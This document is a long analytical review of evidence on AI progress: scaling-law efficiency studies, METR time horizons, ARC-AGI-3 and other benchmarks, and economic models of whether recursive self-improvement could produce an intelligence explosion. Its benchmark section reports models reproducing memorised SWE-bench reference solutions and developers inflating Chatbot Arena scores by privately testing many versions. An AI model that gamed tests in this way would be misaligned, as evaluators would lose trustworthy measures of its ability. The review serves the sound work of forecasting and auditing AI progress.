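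The missing efficiency seems to come mostly from changes that matter more at larger scale. Suppose that an old method has an excess loss of $K_1 C^{-a_1}$ and a new one $K_2 C^{-a_2}$. The new method matches the old with $f$ times less compute, where

$$f = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/a_2} C^{\,1 - a_1/a_2}.$$

If the exponents are equal, $f$ is the same at every scale, which is how Forethought describes better algorithms. If the new exponent is larger, $f$ grows with compute. Gundlach's team found that the transformer had a larger exponent than the LSTM, the standard network for language before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But modern and early transformers had almost the same exponent.

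When the results are extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain and the improved balance between model size and data gives 3.7-fold. All the smaller changes together give 2.6-fold. These factors multiply to about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The extrapolation is very long, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with transformers. But the two big changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way.

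Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attribute more of the progress to data. They trained small models on every combination of seven published recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data with the newest recipe improved it by a factor of about 15 over the whole period, or 1.57 a year, well below Ho's central estimate of threefold a year. The two studies are compatible, since Patel and Han's comparison starts after the transformer was introduced and used too little compute to benefit from changes that help mainly at large scale. They also suspect that careful filtering of data helps small models more than large ones. Epoch AI, in *the least understood driver of ai progress*, accepts that data quality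 and a few scale-dependent changes may both explain much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress.

Part of the yearly gain in efficiency seems to come from developers using larger compute budgets to get more out of old discoveries. On Gundlach's figures, recent transformers appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with a standard transformer. A developer whose compute budget stopped growing would lose that part of the gain as well as the extra chips, and would find it harder to discover the next method whose advantage appears only at scale.

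Scaling curves from past methods can't rule out a new method whose advantage grows with scale. In 2016, a researcher could have fitted an accurate scaling law to LSTMs, extrapolated it to the compute available in 2023, and overestimated the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of several hundred. In a small trial, the transformer's advantage would have been less than tenfold.

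## The record of AI systems in use and under test

Outside scaling experiments, developers buy more chips, collect better data and replace their training methods at the same time. The performance of the systems they release therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes.

### How researchers measure progress

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method works as follows:

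1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length $t$ of a task is the average time that the successful ones need.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's probability of success $p$ across all the tasks:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

4. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success.

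Here $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR times know as little about each project as a new hire would, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

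*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about four minutes. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It uses a new set of longer tasks because METR's older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

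ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The system plays a series of small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. By September a new OpenAI model had scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. MindStudio explains that this run used an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison were tested under less favourable conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with an adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with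 the standard set-up.

The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects that clients paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the AI agent's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

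Open problems in mathematics have no answer key for a model to memorise. Genewein and colleagues list several that AI systems have settled. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations could break down after a finite time, and OpenAI's system constructed a case in which it does, with an outside force acting on the fluid. An AI system also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies, roughly, that quantum computers can't have an exponential advantage on typical inputs to a problem that lacks special structure. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These results have no percentage score, so the main sign of their difficulty is how long people had failed to solve the problems.

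### What each tenfold increase in inputs bought

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, but this figure combines trends of different lengths. Compute per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while the figures for spending (2.5 times a year) and training efficiency (3 times a year) cover only about one decade. The efficiency figure is less certain than the hardware one. A more recent estimate that they cite is six times a year, which would raise the growth of effective compute to more than 20 times a year.

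A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of $2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$ each year. If an input grows by a factor $g$ a year over the same period, each tenfold increase in that input goes with a horizon $10^{1/\log_{10} g}$ times as long:

| Input | Growth per year | Increase in horizon for each tenfold increase in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | about 330 times |
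| Compute of the largest training runs | 4 times | about 46 times |
| Effective compute, main estimate | 10 times | 10 times |
| Effective compute, higher estimate for algorithms | 22.5 times | about 5.5 times |

The first two rows greatly overstate the returns, because each counts only one input when all of them contributed to the gains. The third row is the most reasonable, and it shows the horizon growing in proportion to effective compute. This is a much better return than we would expect from the loss curves. With the exponent that Hoffmann's team found, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of a language model's excess loss.

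These figures describe a correlation, and any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will fit a formula like this, whether or not one causes the other. The periods also don't quite match, since the input trends are averages over a decade or more and the horizon trend is more recent. Developers scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly while it was still a small part of their budgets, so recent returns may be unusually high. "Effective compute" is also somewhat circular, because researchers measure a method's efficiency by the performance it achieves, so a major discovery counts as a larger input rather than a better return.

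The growth rate looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's older data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put annual growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

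### How the answer depends on the scale

Returns that are constant on one scale can diminish on another. Suppose that the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute and that $\beta = 0.6$, a value chosen for illustration. METR's formula then gives:

| Effective compute | Time horizon | Increase in $\alpha$ from the row above | Success rate on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | – | 2% |
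| 10 | 1 hour | 2 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 2 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 2 | 98% |

Capability measured by the horizon shows constant returns, because each additional unit of compute adds the same amount of task length. The same progress measured on the $\alpha$ scale shows sharply diminishing returns, because each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the last, which is the logarithmic relationship Altman describes. The success rate on a fixed test rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so people can easily mistake the slowdown near the test's maximum score for the end of progress.

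The Remote Labor Index has the same ambiguity. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's successes rose about 16-fold, while its failures fell by only 40%, from 97.5% of projects to 58.7%. A company will care more about the rise in successes if it can cheaply discard bad work, and more about the fall in failures if it needs every project done properly.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can settle how fast AI is improving, because none has equal units, as a thermometer does. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that "intelligence" itself is growing exponentially or levelling off. But a measure can still be useful for a particular decision. For example, task length matters to someone who wants to hand over month-long projects to AI, even if it isn't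 a pure measure of intelligence.

Equal proportional increases in task length also don't always bring equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth in horizons up to early 2025 less impressive, but not the growth since, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

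Improvement also looks smaller when people do part of the work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, each with one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

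There is some evidence that progress has sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale similar to $\alpha$ that combines many tests into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which gave METR the data, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI separately found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems,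 though it had too little early data to be sure.

### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, also dispute the evidence from test scores. Their best example in *Why machines will still not rule the world* is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which leading systems scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

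Of these two faults, memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest possible honest score would have been about 84%, so a model near 80% had only about four points left to gain. In that case, the flattening scores would partly reflect faults in the test rather than an end to improvement in AI.

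A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the new problems were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

They cite similar problems with other evaluations. Some commercial models could guess the wrong options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in all circumstances. AI models used to grade answers tend to prefer longer ones and are swayed by citations and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, some developers privately tested many versions of a model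 and published only the best result. This inflates scores even if the versions are equally good. With ten such versions and random errors of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith attribute these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The ARC-AGI-3 scores may be an example. Between March and November 2026, the best score on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 79%, while effective compute grew less than fivefold by the usual estimate. Such a large jump probably reflects methods that suited this test especially well. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, but considered the result a real advance in interactive reasoning.

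None of this can explain proofs of open problems, though it can be unclear how much of the work the system did alone. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its Navier–Stokes system had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, the company's coding tool. This uncertainty does not affect whether the proof is correct.

### The AI100 panel on the limits of scaling

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the conclusions of the November 2026 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to greater compute and data, but thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that compute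 for leading models costs too much. It also finds that AI's effects do not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns.

The panel expects the next phase of AI to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, which are also design parameters. It does not predict that AI will stop improving. If spending on hardware stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, effective compute would grow by roughly $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ times a year. With the proportional returns in the earlier table, the time horizon would then double about every 5.5 months instead of every 3.6, so progress would slow but come nowhere near a halt. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

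### New tests and paid work

The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss than most tests, because clients paid for the work and reviewers compare the whole result with a professional's. The share of projects on which the best agent matched the professional rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. That is strong evidence that the gains extend beyond programming puzzles, although the best agent still fell short on most projects.

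Models have done less well in private tests of office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that scored highest on its index. METR's November update also covered tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

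In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's time-horizon chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how staff use their models. Extrapolating from the chart, the best model of September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the gap to 33 and 41 times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

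Naam acknowledges the objection that some real requests may be impossible. Suppose that 15% of them are. To succeed on 80% overall, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, and with $\beta = 0.6$ this alone makes the horizon five times shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect worker would have no horizon at that reliability. Impossible requests could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear product to deliver, which may be why progress on them has been much faster than Naam's figures suggest.

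### Returns to running many copies

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once, and some large teams of agents have finished very large projects. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated Bun, a piece of software with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. VentureBeat attributed the Navier–Stokes result to a swarm of 10,000 agents.

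The first two projects were very large, but they consisted largely of pieces that agents could work on separately and check automatically. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so it would not count such work as one very long task. These projects are therefore good evidence that copies save time, but weaker evidence that a team can do something none of its members could do alone.

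In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. In the experiments Naam reviews, these gains are far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume.

METR's data suggest that one reason is that copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks, but they did so on only about two thirds. Running more copies therefore helps much less than it would if their attempts were independent.

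Even the gains in speed have a limit if some steps must wait for others. When a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, $n$ agents can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

If 5% of a project is sequential, 100 agents finish it about 17 times faster than one agent, and a million agents only about 20 times faster. But an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so a developer may be willing to pay for many extra agents that add little speed.

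Naam also cites OpenAI's research staff, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, ten times the tokens would produce about 25% more experiments. That is a small return, but experiments also need chips to run on, and adding agents doesn't add chips. The agents may also have used the extra tokens to choose or analyse experiments better, which wouldn't show up in the number of experiments.

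The returns from running more copies could improve, because organising a team is a skill that can be learned. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many teams of agents relied on elaborate prompts at the time, and expected this to change. In an essay on parallel research, Epoch AI argues that forecasts need to consider both how fast research effort grows and how fast people get better at using more of it at once. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems would change the conclusion. Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished Naam's essay, wasn't sure how much the limits on swarms matter while individual models keep improving quickly.

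## Economic estimates of whether progress gets harder

Developers use AI systems to help find better training methods. If each improvement makes the systems better at finding the next one, progress could speed up even though each input on its own has diminishing returns. Economists have a simple model of when this would happen, but only rough estimates of its parameters.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

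In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is too strong, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If the first improvement were 10% and each later one were half the size of the one before, no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first, however many were built.

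David Chalmers closed this gap with a further premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, the improvements don't shrink. Yudkowsky treats the question as one of estimating "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by applying its improved abilities to itself. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, argues that the burden of proof is on those who believe in an intelligence explosion. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design has the same diminishing returns as computer chess.

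The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures, so a system twice as good at research might need all its extra ability just to keep progress steady.

The usual evidence that progress gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of several industries with their research effort. They calculated that research productivity in the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by about half every 13 years. The study also gives the 18-fold increase in researchers behind Moore's law. So Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find. Whether self-improving AI would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

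### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard model in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computation, and let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

where the left side is the growth rate of efficiency and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many people make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is lower. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate at which a team of fixed size can improve it further.

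The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$. When $\lambda = 1$, solving the equation shows that $A^{\beta}$ grows in proportion to cumulative effort once the starting level is negligible. Doubling cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by $2^{1/\beta} = 2^{r}$, so efficiency doubles $r$ times.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency then means twice the research, so $R = cA$ for some constant $c$, and the growth rate becomes

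$$\theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

It rises as $A$ rises only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the same as $r > 1$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes a year:

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
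| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

$\beta$ is positive in all three rows, which means ideas get harder to find. In the first row, the machines improve faster than the problems get harder, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 3.4 years. This result shows how little we can conclude from the fact that research gets harder, though it shouldn't be taken literally.

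If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth rate on the left of the equation is constant, so $r$ must equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In Bloom's figures for Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or grew about 35% a year, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. So $r$ was roughly 5, even though Moore's law is the most popular example of ideas getting harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues found an $r$ of about 0.32, and its own replication gave 0.25.

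### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and measure how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. The resulting $r$ is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12.

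With $r = 0.83$ and $\lambda = 1$, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take about 20 years instead of 10. This slowdown is much gentler than suggested by "fizzle", Epoch AI's term for this outcome.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logical conditions. The median estimate of $r$ was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate for efficiency and counts of published authors to measure effort. The model also requires the cost of running an AI researcher, but the vision data measure how much computation training takes, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

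Forethought's 2025 simulations of automated AI research, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a wider range of values for $r$, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a near standstill to a rapid explosion, and the central estimates are close to the threshold.

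### Whether experiments need more chips

All of these calculations assume that thinking is the only input to research. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips stays fixed in the model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace research effort with a combination of research compute $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

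Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, more careful thought about which experiments to run can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits everything. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows but compute does not, with equal weights on both inputs and equal starting amounts:

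| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 320,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still $r > 1$. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the condition becomes $r > 2$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

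They estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and these companies used much more compute per researcher, as we would expect if they could easily replace researchers with chips. This gave the estimate of 2.58 in the table.

But the models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the latest model needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, each experiment had become *more* expensive relative to salaries, and the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

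The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and they aren't enough to show which is right, partly because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for that year is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. An error in the ratio by a constant factor would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both, especially the second.

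The disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full size, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand experiments. The ablation studies by Gundlach and colleagues favour the more pessimistic model, because the most valuable past discoveries showed much of their advantage only in large models. However, Whitfill and Wu assume that skill at extrapolating from small experiments stays constant, and AI researchers might improve it.

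### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole feedback loop. They ask when AI progress would speed up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

$$r \times u \times s > 1,$$

where $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $s$ is the number of points gained each time software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72.

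They set $r$ to 1 because software efficiency and research effort were both roughly tripling each year. They set $s$ to 6.5 based on the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. The condition then requires $u$ to be above $1/6.5$, or about 15%. This means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the next doubling to take no longer than the last.

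One estimate of what a point was actually worth comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the strength of the loop is roughly 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. With outside inputs fixed and $\lambda = 1$, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

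A loop of this strength loses part of its gain on every pass. The title of Nathan Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* describes this possibility well. Lambert expects AI coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but he is unsure which tasks models will master next outside code and the command line.

Even a lossy loop can matter a great deal. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength $\ell$ eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by

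$$\frac{1}{1-\ell},$$

because every improvement brings a further, smaller one. At $\ell = 0.56$ the pace is 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. Progress can therefore become much faster without ever becoming self-sustaining.

#### How far the calibration can be trusted

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gain, and cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point. Human labour is also only one part of research effort, so even if the engineers' fourfold gain were accurate, it would increase total effort less than fourfold.

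But if the value has risen recently, a two-year average can be lower than the recent value. If the first eight points had made research only 15% more productive and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent value would already be at the threshold. One comparison of research decisions gives some evidence of a rise. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

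The result is just as sensitive to $r$. One 2026 estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold. Keeping the 9% and changing only the growth rates gives:

| Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of research effort per year | $r$ | Gain needed per point | Strength of the loop |
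|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.48 | 32% | 0.27 |

The first row is the published calibration. In the second, AI is just as useful to researchers, but the conclusion is reversed. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

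#### Accelerations that run out

The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half. Further work on the first process then saves almost nothing. Some components are also close to a natural limit. If low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

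They also allow for systems that become excellent at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Software and mathematics might advance quickly because their answers can be checked, while messier jobs change slowly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that improvements in AI research would spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. He also thinks AI research has many checkable measures of progress, such as loss on unseen text or how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing a measure that a system can't exploit is most of the work of building AGI. The transformer supports Patel's argument, but it is only one discovery, and people chose the problem and recognised that the solution was general.

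### Naam's estimate and the evidence from Anthropic

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) refers to the same model and reaches a more pessimistic result. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Labour's share of research effort could explain some of the difference from 0.56. If that share is a third, the fourfold gain for engineers raises total effort by a factor of only $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$, which makes the loop about five times too weak. Naam still expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

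In the formula above, his estimated loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would make software progress only 11% to 25% faster in the long run. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

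This is evidence against Naam's view, but weaker than it seems. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. A company that suddenly starts using AI much more can also get a temporary boost larger than the long-run effect. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

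If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
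2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about ten times.

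Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with this account. But on this account, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the overall pace, so the returns to labour alone diminish very steeply.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the second step. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

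$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

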